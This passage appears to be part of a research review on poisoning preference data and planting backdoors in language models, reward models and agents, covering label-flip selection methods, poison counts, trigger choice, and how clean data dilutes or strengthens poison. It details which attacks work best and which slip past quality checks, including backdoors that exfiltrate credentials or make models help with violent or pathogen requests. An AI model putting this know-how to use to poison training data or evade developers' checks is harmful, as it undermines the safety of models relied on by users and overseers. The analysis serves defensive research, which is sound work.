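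The main experiments used single responses marked good or bad rather than comparisons, although the attack also worked with DPO. The result shows that preference training can teach a model something about a subject on which it has no unpoisoned data. It doesn't show how much harder it would have been to change the model's beliefs about a real animal with the same 200 examples. Rando and Tramèr's 2023 jailbreak backdoor also had a single-topic variant, but it relied on a trigger.

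### Choosing the most informative safety comparisons

A much larger experiment on preference data tested three ways of choosing which labels to flip. For *SAFER* (2026), Shi, Xie and colleagues trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels, or roughly 510 to 5,100 comparisons.

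One method chose comparisons at random. Another used the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses, presumably flipping the comparisons with the largest differences first. The third, SAFER, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which people can interpret. Shi's team identified 32 features closely related to safety, such as those active in refusals or in harmful content, and flipped the comparisons in which the preferred response looked much safer than the rejected one based on those features.

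The retrained reward models were tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons with known answers. Before poisoning, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 92.3% on safety and 89.4% on chat, and the larger model scored 94.9% on safety and 89.1% on chat.

| Model | Choice of flips | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 1% | Safety, 2.5% | Safety, 5% | Chat, 0.5% flipped | Chat, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
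| 1 billion | Random | 93.2 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| 1 billion | Score difference | 89.9 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 57.5 |
| 1 billion | SAFER | 83.1 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| 3 billion | Random | 94.7 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 90.2 | 84.6 |
| 3 billion | Score difference | 93.2 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 54.5 |
| 3 billion | SAFER | 86.9 | 84.2 | 82.2 | 75.1 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

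In the smaller model, about 510 flips chosen by SAFER lowered the safety score by 9 points, while ten times as many random flips left it unchanged. The next 4,600 or so of SAFER's flips lowered the score by only another 11 points. The most effective comparisons were flipped first, and the counting model also predicts that early flips do the most damage.

SAFER's attack barely affected chat scores. Flipping labels by score difference harmed chat even more than safety, bringing the chat score close to the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who tracked only chat quality would have noticed the second attack but not SAFER's.

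The choice of comparisons mattered most when few labels were flipped. Shi and colleagues repeated the attack on the smaller model with an autoencoder they had not tuned on safety data. With 0.5% of labels flipped, the safety score was 91.1%, compared with 83.1% for the full method. With 5% flipped, the two scores were only 2 points apart.

These results show which comparisons are most informative about safety, but they do not test thin coverage. The whole dataset is about safety, and the attack ranked comparisons by the strength of their safety signal, not by how many similar comparisons there were. If anything, the experiment shows that an attacker can do considerable damage in a well-covered area with a poison rate of 0.5%.

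Thin coverage could still have contributed. In the version of PKU-SafeRLHF that Kumar's team analysed, only 16% of comparisons ranked a safe response above an unsafe one. If the same were true of all 102,000 comparisons, and SAFER's first 510 flips all came from this group, about 3% of the group would have been flipped. That is six times the overall poison rate but far below the share needed for a reversal in the counting model. The flips may have been concentrated in a narrower kind of comparison, or they may have changed features that the reward model uses across many kinds. It is hard to tell because Shi's team did not report how the flips were distributed by topic.

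Another experiment suggests that near-ties can be good targets for an attacker. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after flipping 30% of the labels. Flipping the comparisons with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed what the models learned, while flipping those with the largest differences left most of it intact. In the smaller model, with 86 million parameters, flipping near-ties reversed 40% of preferences, compared with 23% for clear cases.

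This seems to conflict with the result from Shi's team, who did damage by flipping the labels on pairs with large score differences. But Wu flipped at least six times as large a share of the labels and used general conversations, so the experiments don't show which pairs an attacker should choose.

Safety preferences may also be unusually resistant to random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models with 8 billion parameters trained on HelpSteer2, a general dataset of graded responses, with varying amounts of label noise. Safety accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 74% and 90% except when all labels were random. Accuracy on reasoning and difficult chat questions fell more. The paper attributes the difference to a clearer signal in safety preferences. HelpSteer2 is mainly about helpfulness, so this resistance probably came partly from earlier training or from comparisons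 on other subjects, which would help protect thinly covered safety topics. However, random noise is a much weaker test than an attack aimed at one topic.

### Varying the number of honest comparisons

The most direct test of thin coverage would keep the false comparisons fixed and vary the number of honest ones in the same area. A limited search found no such experiment on preference data.

The closest match is *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which used fine-tuning examples instead of comparisons. It reports that the planted behaviour became more common as clean examples were added to a fixed set of 600 poisoned ones, so clean data does not always dilute an attack.

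For comparisons, the counting model predicts the opposite. Suppose an attacker injects 50 false comparisons into an area where 90% of honest labels are correct. The reward model would give the safe response a 45% chance of winning with 50 honest comparisons, 82% with 500 and 89% with 5,000. To test this, researchers could add honest comparisons in that area and remove the same number on other subjects, which would keep the poison rate constant. They would also need to repeat the experiment with several sets of false comparisons and compare each poisoned model with a clean one trained on the same honest data.

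## Backdoor triggers as inputs with no clean data

An area can also have no honest comparisons, and most backdoor experiments test this case. A typical trigger is a string that honest users and annotators never write, so every training item that contains it comes from the attacker. Poison therefore makes up 100% of the triggered data, however large the dataset is.

### An exception that nothing contradicts

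Suppose a reward model has learned from ordinary comparisons to score refusals of dangerous requests 2.20 higher than helpful responses. An attacker injects comparisons in which the request contains a trigger and the helpful response wins. The reward model can fit these by treating the trigger as an exception. In the counting model, only the penalty for departing from the general rule then counteracts the false comparisons. That penalty was worth 44 correct labels in the earlier example with $\lambda=10$, so 44 false comparisons give the two responses equal scores, whatever the size of the dataset. A million more comparisons without the trigger would confirm the general rule but provide no information about whether the trigger is an exception.

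This holds only if $\lambda$ stays the same as the dataset grows. If training averages the loss over the dataset and then adds a fixed penalty, $\lambda$ in effect grows with the dataset, and so does the number of false comparisons needed. Only experiments can show which description is closer to real language models.

### 250 documents in pretraining

The best-known experiments are by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model saw about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the larger models also trained on far more clean text. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that many tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and repeated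 each combination of model size, token count and poison count three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded.

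The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poison rate fell more than 20-fold without weakening the attack.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They also took copies of the model from early, middle and late in its original training and trained each on batches containing only poisoned samples. All three learned the backdoor within four batches, or about 4,100 samples, although the late copy had seen four times as much clean text as the early one.

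The number of poisoned samples was the main factor, but their density in each batch also mattered. When the team put more poisoned samples in each batch, the attack required more of them in total. They suggest that a model has to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a densely poisoned batch uses up many samples in one update.

### Fine-tuning with more harmless data

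Souly's team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused harmful requests, to comply when a request ended with three invented Latin-sounding words. The fine-tuning datasets contained harmful questions with this trigger and a harmful answer, harmful questions without the trigger and a refusal, and ordinary harmless instructions. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 items hardly changed the attack success rate.

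The design explains much of this result. The number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned items, and only the harmless data grew. Poison therefore made up half of the items about harmful requests and all of the items with the trigger at every dataset size, even as its share of the whole dataset fell. The experiment shows that a developer cannot dilute a backdoor with unrelated data, but it did not test a hundred times as many refusals, or refusals of requests that contain the trigger.

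The team repeated the German experiment by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 questions and answers. At all three sizes, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned items. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. They fitted a formula to these runs, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned items:

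$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 items to 100,000 adds only about five to the number of poisoned items needed for any given success rate. The team cautions that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is not reliable for much larger datasets.

"Near-constant" refers to changes in the amount of clean data. Other changes to training mattered much more. With 1,000 items, lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, raised the number of poisoned items needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poison came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 20 poisoned items were not enough. The attack also needed more poisoned items after 10,000 harmless items than after 1,000, so in this arrangement unrelated clean data did make the backdoor harder to plant.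 Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with an agent. The trigger was a system date in 2026, and the planted behaviour was an extra tool call that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, but runs with about 1,000 or more often did. The poison rate did not predict success, and 750 examples could fail even when they made up 49% of the data.

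This is weaker evidence against dilution than Souly's, because the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. It does show that no single number is enough for every backdoor. Near the threshold, success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed. The clean examples mainly affected whether the behaviour stayed tied to its trigger, a role that *Homeopathic Learning* also describes.

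None of these experiments used comparisons. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning train a model to reproduce the poisoned text directly, whereas a comparison only shows that one response was preferred to another.

### PoisonBench

The broadest evidence on preference data comes from Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, a benchmark first released in 2024. They used two types of attack to plant backdoors, mostly by DPO, in 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

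The content injection attack altered 3% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF. It added a trigger to the prompt and used an OpenAI model to rewrite the preferred response to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The alignment deterioration attack altered 5% of the comparisons in UltraFeedback. It added the trigger and swapped the labels on pairs of similar overall quality, so that the response marked as preferred was worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty.

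Vulnerability varied widely between models, and larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. With content injection, the share of triggered responses that mentioned the target rose by less than 1 percentage point on average in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Alignment deterioration lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points but honesty scores by at most 12. Without the trigger, most models stayed within 2 points of a clean model.

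Content injection also allows a rough check on the effect of thin coverage, because the four targets differed in how often they appeared in the honest data. The original training responses mentioned Starbucks 70 times, Tesla 109, immigration 274 and Trump 603. Averaged over the 22 models, the attack raised mentions by 34 points for Starbucks, 16 for Tesla, 35 for immigration and 31 for Trump, so rarer targets were not easier to inject. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only four targets and the roughly 4,800 poisoned comparisons far outnumbered the honest mentions of any of them.

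Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found what they call a log-linear relationship. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the fitted equation is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of responses that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poison rate. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four:

| Poison rate | Poisoned comparisons | Predicted responses that mention Tesla |
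|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 161 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 1,608 | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4,824 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 8,040 | 79% |

This equation suggests that, at least for Tesla, the first 1,600 false comparisons have almost no visible effect and most of the change comes after 4,800. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model.

Fu's team always used the same 160,800 comparisons, so the poison *rate* and the *count* of poisoned comparisons rose together, and the equation fits equally well with either. The relationship with the rate is therefore compatible with Souly's finding that only the count matters. In Souly's experiments, success also rose with the number of poisoned items, while the amount of clean data made little difference. Testing whether the same is true of comparisons would require repeating the PoisonBench attack with a fixed number of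 poisoned comparisons in datasets of different sizes.

### Rare triggers and common ones

The benchmark also offers some evidence on whether a trigger works better when honest prompts lack it. Fu and colleagues repeated the Tesla attack with eight triggers. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the share of responses that mentioned Tesla.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
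|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| "take a nap" | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| "....." | 20.6 | 1.9 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| ":)" | 5.1 | 48.3 |

People would hardly ever add the three most effective triggers to a chatbot question. "Please" is common, and it barely worked. If 5% of the honest prompts contained it, about 7,800 honest comparisons would compete with the 4,800 poisoned ones. Few of the honest comparisons would mention Tesla, so they would not label mentioning it as bad, but they would keep training the model to give ordinary answers to polite requests.

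Rarity cannot fully explain the differences, though. A smiley is surely rarer in these prompts than the word "think", yet it was a much weaker trigger on both models. Fu and colleagues attribute the differences to how badly a trigger fits the surrounding text. Strings that fit badly also tend to be rare, and eight triggers are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

A few poisoned comparisons can also create a backdoor that affects inputs absent from the training data. In another test, the team added a current year to every prompt, using 2022 or 2023 for clean comparisons and 2024 or 2025 for poisoned ones. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023 and between 27 and 32 for every year from 2024 to 2027. No training comparison mentioned 2026 or 2027, so the model had apparently learned to behave differently in later years in general.

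### Anger as a trigger

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, used an angry tone as the trigger, which ordinary users produce without meaning to. They took violent requests from HH-RLHF, added angry remarks written by GPT-4.1, and marked the more harmful response as preferred. They wanted a model that helps with violent requests when the user sounds angry and behaves normally otherwise. They also used the poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning, so DPO was not the only possible source of the effect.

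They compared this with a backdoor that used one rare word. The table shows the share of harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Trigger in the poisoned data | Poison rate | Triggers seen in training | New angry remarks | Normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 1% | 71.0% | 47.8% | 23.5% |
| 100 angry remarks | 1% | 69.3% | 71.7% | 23.7% |
| One rare word | 10% | 87.4% | 51.2% | 28.0% |
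| 2,000 angry remarks | 10% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 28.1% |

The angry backdoor worked as well on new remarks as on those in the training data, so the model had learned something more general than a list of phrases. But not all of the 71.7% is due to learning about anger. The model poisoned with a rare word also gave harmful responses to 47.8% of violent requests with new angry remarks, only 24 points lower. Neither model was well behaved without its trigger, since nearly a quarter of responses to normal inputs were harmful.

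The attack also worked with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. With 1% of the data poisoned, two smaller models gave harmful responses to 57% and 66% of requests with new angry remarks, compared with 42% and 44% after poisoning with the rare word.

This trigger is closer to a naturally rare group than an invented string is. The attack drew its prompts from honest comparisons about violent requests in HH-RLHF, and some of the users who made those requests may well have been angry. Dutta and colleagues did not count such comparisons or vary their number. They say they do not assume this group is more vulnerable than others, and they leave differences in susceptibility to future work.

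Anger is harder to use as a trigger than a rare word because people express it in many ways, and the poisoned data has to cover a range of them. About 100 different remarks worked best with 1% poison, and about 2,000 with 10%. With more remarks than that, each was repeated too few times, which weakened the backdoor. An attacker who targets requests about pathogens would presumably face the same trade-off between variety and repetition.

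### Why backdoors are easy to plant

Several theoretical papers derive the advantage of empty areas mathematically, although they study classifiers and not preference training. The simplest derivation is by Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*. They consider an ideal classifier that predicts exactly the share of each label found in its training data. Let $s(x)$ be the local share of poison among training inputs like $x$, all of it labelled with the attacker's target class $t$. Their formula can then take the form

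$$P_{\text{poisoned}}(t\mid x)=\big(1-s(x)\big)\,P_{\text{clean}}(t\mid x)+s(x)$$

Suppose the poison rate is 0.1% and a clean classifier would give the target class a probability of 5%. If the attacker puts all the poison among inputs that make up 10% of the clean data, poison is about 1% of the training data for those inputs, and the probability rises to 6%. If those inputs make up only 0.001% of the clean data, poison is 99% of their training data, and the probability rises to 99%. Predictions on common inputs hardly change, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the attack.

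If the area has no clean data, $s(x)$ is 1 at any poison rate above zero, so an ideal classifier with unlimited data would always learn the backdoor. A real model has a finite number of examples, so whether it learns the backdoor depends on how many poisoned examples it sees rather than on the poison rate.

Other papers describe sparse areas by how much the clean data varies in a given direction. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) proves that the best trigger shifts inputs in the direction where clean data varies least. If the clean data doesn't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small shift can work, because it moves the input into what the paper calls "unused space". *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) also finds that low-variance directions are best for the attacker, because the classifier has little signal there to counteract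 the change. But it adds that a trigger can be too strong, making the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model soon stops learning from them.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, ask how much stronger a trigger must be when there is less poison. They solve the problem exactly for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. If the model's features are fixed, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of one class that the attacker poisons. If the model can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. With a ten-thousandth of the poison, the trigger must therefore be 100 times as strong if the features are fixed, but only 10 times as strong if the model can learn such a feature. In a simulation based on handwritten digits, with 1% poison and the same trigger,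 the attack succeeded 97% of the time with a learned feature and 15% without one. The effect on clean accuracy is proportional to $\pi^2$, so it almost vanishes when there is little poison.

Their formulas also make triggers easier to plant in low-variance directions. This agrees with the other two papers, although the commentary on the formulas states the reverse. They present the result as a theoretical counterpart to Souly's. It is consistent with a near-constant number of poisoned documents but does not derive one, because the theory assumes unlimited data. The trigger also still has to become stronger as the poison rate falls. Their simulations used poison fractions of 1% and above, hundreds to thousands of times the rates at which 250 documents worked in Souly's pretraining runs.

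### From triggers to rare natural situations

The variance results suggest that a rare topic and an invented string differ only in degree. A yes-or-no feature that appears in a share $p$ of the data has variance $p(1-p)$. The variance is 0 for a string nobody uses, about 0.001 for a topic found in one prompt in a thousand, and 0.25 for a feature found in half the prompts. The counting model gives a similar result, since a handful of honest comparisons adds little to the number of false ones an attacker needs. With $\lambda=10$ and 90% of honest labels correct, an attacker needs 44 false comparisons to force a tie for a trigger, 84 for an area with 50 honest comparisons, and 16,044 for an area with 20,000.

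The bigger difference is probably how easily the model can treat the area as an exception. Related knowledge exists in both cases, since Llama had learned to refuse harmful requests before Souly's team fine-tuned it, and it still learned to comply when the trigger was present. The trigger appeared in every poisoned item and nowhere else, so it marked the exception perfectly. Requests about pathogens have no such mark and share words and ideas with honest questions about medicine, biology and other weapons, so a model that learns to help with them may have to change how it treats those questions as well. In the classifier experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the smallest natural groups resisted attack even with two thirds of their labels flipped, which rarely happens with a good trigger. The near-constant count therefore probably underestimates how much poison a rare topic would take, perhaps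 by a lot.

Some natural situations do come with a clear mark, especially for agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an agent run a command to download and start an attacker's program. They compared two triggers, a string of rare punctuation marks and ordinary-looking file paths that contained a company's name. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, about 100 million tokens. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. The ordinary trigger worked even with paths that were absent from the poison.

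So a trigger doesn't have to look strange to be effective. The comparison did not isolate the effect of rarity, because the paths were part of the user's request, while the rare string was in extra text such as a log or a chat message. Hu and colleagues also did not report how often the company's name appeared in honest documents.

A tool released after a developer has collected its preference comparisons would be much like one of these triggers. The tool's name is a fixed string that appears whenever the agent can use the tool, and no clean comparison contains that string. The evidence from backdoors probably applies more directly to such a tool than to a dangerous subject that people can describe in many ways.

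## When clean data weakens a poison and when it strengthens it

A developer who cannot find the poisoned items in a dataset can still add clean ones. This hardly helped against the backdoors in the previous section, where a near-constant number of poisoned items was enough to implant the backdoor regardless of the amount of clean data. In other experiments, clean data weakened the poison, but in one series the poison barely worked without clean data. The effect seems to depend on what the clean data has in common with the poisoned data.

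### A poison that clean data dilutes

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made models favour a chosen person, country or religion. They told a teacher model to love the target, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to general prompts. They then deleted any answer that seemed to refer to the target and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student became much more likely to name Catholicism when asked for a favourite, and further filtering did not reliably prevent this.

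Most of their datasets were entirely poisoned, but in one experiment they mixed in clean answers. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean items worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both sets were 40% poisoned, so success followed the poison rate rather than the count. The test was small, with one target, one student model and only a twofold difference in dataset size. The choice of prompts also mattered a lot. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than a fifth of the time for the same number of answers to less open-ended prompts.

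The results probably differ from those of the backdoor experiments because this attack had no trigger. It changed the model's answers in general, so every clean item counteracts it by showing a normal answer to the same sort of prompt. Clean documents that lack a rare trigger don't counteract a backdoor in this way.

A result on subliminal learning also fits this explanation. In subliminal learning, which *Phantom Transfer* builds on, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to the trait. According to *Homeopathic Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that the effect nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased model.

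### A backdoor that needs clean data

*Homeopathic Learning*, released in November 2026, describes the opposite effect, in which clean data strengthens a poison. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to respond only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only responses that were plain lists of integers, so the 5,000 poisoned items contained no German words. A copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these items never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the unmodified model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on this mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and 0% of the time when it did not.

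Adding data also makes training longer, so the researchers trained a model on the 5,000 poisoned items alone for as many steps as the full mixture had taken. It still never answered in German. Adding more poisoned items didn't make up for the lack of clean data either. Training on 100,000 poisoned items alone led to German answers at most 4% of the time. Removing the trigger names from all the items reduced the rate to 0% in all nine settings the researchers tried, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

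They also varied the poison rate in a dataset of 30,000 items. The share of German answers was 0% when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the items were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the peak was 46% at a poison rate of 35%, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain.

Clean data could not make up for too little poison. With 100,000 clean items, the model never answered in German after training on 400 poisoned items, but it did so 18% of the time with 500 and 70% with 1,500. When the amount of poison was near this minimum, too much clean data weakened the backdoor again. With 500 poisoned items, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean items, but 0% and 2% with 200,000, apparently because most batches no longer contained any poison.

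The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In the experiment mentioned earlier, the 600 poisoned examples used outdated bird names, and the planted behaviour was to answer like someone from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 current bird names raised the rate of such answers in Qwen3-8B from 8.1% to 71.9%. These figures are probably too high. An AI judge scored the answers, and when the researchers checked 220 that it had counted as 19th-century in related runs, the main human rater agreed on only 55.5%.

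Another experiment used examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Each poisoned example had a system prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on 970 such examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that system prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. The researchers then replaced 80% of the examples with ordinary answers under an ordinary system prompt. The rate under the poisoned prompt rose to 15.7%, even though the model had seen only a fifth as many poisoned examples. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate was 4.5%. Someone who tested the reward-hacking examples on their own could easily have concluded that they were almost harmless.

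The clearest example is an image classifier. The researchers took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch in one corner and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The patch almost always made the trained network read a digit from 0 to 4 as a 7, but it did so for only 9.8% of the other digits. After the researchers added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, the patch worked on 60.5% of the other digits. When they instead added 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the figure fell to 6.2%, so the increase was not due to dataset size alone.

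### The task or the trigger

In the number-list experiment, every poisoned item has two features that could explain the trait: the task, continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, the name Michael. The researchers model this ambiguity with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Let $t$ be the weight on the task and $g$ the weight on the trigger. A poisoned item has both features and a target of 1 (the trait is present). A clean item has only the task and a target of 0. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean items, training minimizes

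$$n_p(1-t-g)^2 + n_c\,t^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,g^2$$

The last two terms are the penalty. The researchers assume that $c$ is much larger than $a$, because a name is a small part of the input and needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $n_p(1-t-g)=(a+n_c)\,t=c\,g$, and therefore

$$g=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}$$

The table shows how strongly the trait should appear on three kinds of input, where 1 is full strength. It uses the paper's illustrative constants, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, with 5,000 poisoned items.

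| Input | Poison alone | With 100,000 clean number lists |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger only (a chat question from Michael) | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Task only (a number list for someone else) | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Task and trigger (a number list for Michael) | 0.99 | 0.77 |

When the training data contains only poisoned examples, attributing the trait to the task incurs a smaller penalty than attributing it to the trigger, so the trait hardly appears in a chat. Adding clean number lists rules out the task as the cause and leaves the trigger as the remaining explanation.

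The bottom row is important for attacks on a thinly covered area. On inputs like the poisoned ones, clean data makes the trait somewhat weaker. The digit classifier was similar in that the patch worked on the digits 0 to 4 with or without clean images of them. The clean images changed how far the patch's effect carried over to digits the attacker had never poisoned. An attacker who corrupts comparisons about pathogens to get dangerous answers about pathogens does not need this transfer. It would matter more to someone who plants the behaviour on one task and wants it to appear on others that share a feature, such as the name of a company or a software tool.

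For clean data that resembles the poison less closely, the paper multiplies $n_c$ by a similarity $q$ between 0 and 1. Unrelated data has $q=0$, which leaves $g$ at 0.03 however much of it there is. The experiments fit this fairly well. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced German answers to 0%. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate was 6.7% with poison alone, 15.7% with closely matching clean data, 9.7% with general instructions as the clean data, and 6.0% with maths problems.

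The regression is less successful in other respects. For a fixed dataset size and closely matching clean data, it predicts a peak with about half the items poisoned, not 30%. It also cannot explain why a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned items with no clean data. Nor does it have a term for the optimizer, although the same model did not learn the backdoor, even from a mixture of clean and poisoned items, when the researchers trained it with plain gradient descent instead of an adaptive optimizer.

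### Count and share in one equation

The same regression can reproduce both the count result and the share result. If there is no trigger, as in *Phantom Transfer*, the weight $g$ disappears and the best value of the remaining weight is

$$t=\frac{n_p}{n_p+n_c+a}$$

This is almost exactly the poison rate. It equals 0.396 for 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean items, and 0.398 for 4,000 and 6,000.

If there is a trigger and plenty of matching clean data without it, the formula for $g$ approaches

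$$g=\frac{n_p}{n_p+c}$$

$g$ now depends only on the number of poisoned items. With 5,000 of them, $g$ is about 0.77 whether there are a million clean items or a billion.

Suppose that the developer also has $m$ clean items that contain the trigger. These contradict the poison directly, and the weight becomes

$$g=\frac{n_p}{n_p+m+c}$$

With 5,000 such items it falls from 0.77 to 0.43, and with 50,000 it falls to 0.09. What counts here is the local share among items that contain the trigger. A rare topic can take the place of the trigger in this calculation, which suggests the following effects on an attack aimed at pathogen requests:

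| Clean data | Example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the attacked area | Honest comparisons on pathogen requests | Weakens the attack more with every item |
| Just outside it | Honest comparisons on other dangerous requests | Weakens the attack up to a limit, and confines it to pathogen requests |
| Unrelated | Honest comparisons on cooking | Almost none |

Clean data just outside the poisoned area gives only limited protection. As with the related comparisons in the counting model, enough false labels about pathogens can overcome it. This clean data also stops the bad behaviour from spreading to fraud and weapons, where a developer would be more likely to notice it.

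General safety data is an inefficient remedy for a poison that targets a narrow topic such as pathogens. If a developer buys 10,000 honest comparisons on dangerous requests and 1% of them concern pathogens, only 100 cover the attacked topic. Most of the other 9,900 would help the reward model distinguish pathogen requests from other requests.

### Corrective data and later training

Souly and colleagues trained two GPT-3.5 Turbo models to switch to German after a trigger, using 90 poisoned items for one and 180 for the other. They then fine-tuned both models on examples that contradicted this behaviour, in which German questions were answered in English. About 100 of these examples, a number similar to the number of poisoned items, cut the attack success rate to below 30%, though not to zero.

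The corrective questions apparently did not contain the trigger, so they did not quite fall inside the attacked area. They taught the model to avoid the planted behaviour even where German would have been a natural choice. For pathogens, the equivalent might be refusals of requests that come with a plausible reason for asking. Evidence about clean data that does contain the trigger is more indirect. In PoisonBench, the word "please", which is common in honest prompts, was one of the weakest triggers.

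Unrelated data can also weaken a backdoor if it comes after the poison. When Souly's team put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 harmless items afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero, although mixing the same amount of harmless data with the poison had made little difference. The regression cannot represent this because it ignores the order of the data. It is unclear how useful this is to a developer, since an attacker who supplies labels throughout a project would have poison in the last batches too.

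Forgetting was slower in pretraining. The team trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on five batches of only poisoned data near the end of its training, then on about 1,000 clean batches, and the attack's success rate fell only gradually. At first the model also reacted to some phrases that resembled the trigger, but this soon stopped. So for a while, the clean data left the backdoor in place and made it harder to discover.

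Pallakonda and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for their tool-using agent. The attacker needs enough poisoned examples to plant the backdoor, but if these outnumber the clean ones, the agent starts to misbehave without the trigger. A developer could therefore make a hidden attack harder by keeping the clean dataset small, though this would presumably make the model much worse.

### How the required poison grows with the dataset

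An attacker who wants to change all of a model's answers should need poison in proportion to the size of the dataset, but a backdoor with a rare trigger needs hardly any more poison as the dataset grows. In the formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned items needed grows roughly as $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. Anthropic, which worked on the project, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour than the backdoors in the study.

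Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* that a single poisoned item can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear regression, linear classification and a two-layer network. The same is true of the ridge regression if the trigger feature is so prominent that the penalty on it is tiny. With $c=0.1$ and plenty of clean data, one poisoned item gives a trigger weight of 0.91.

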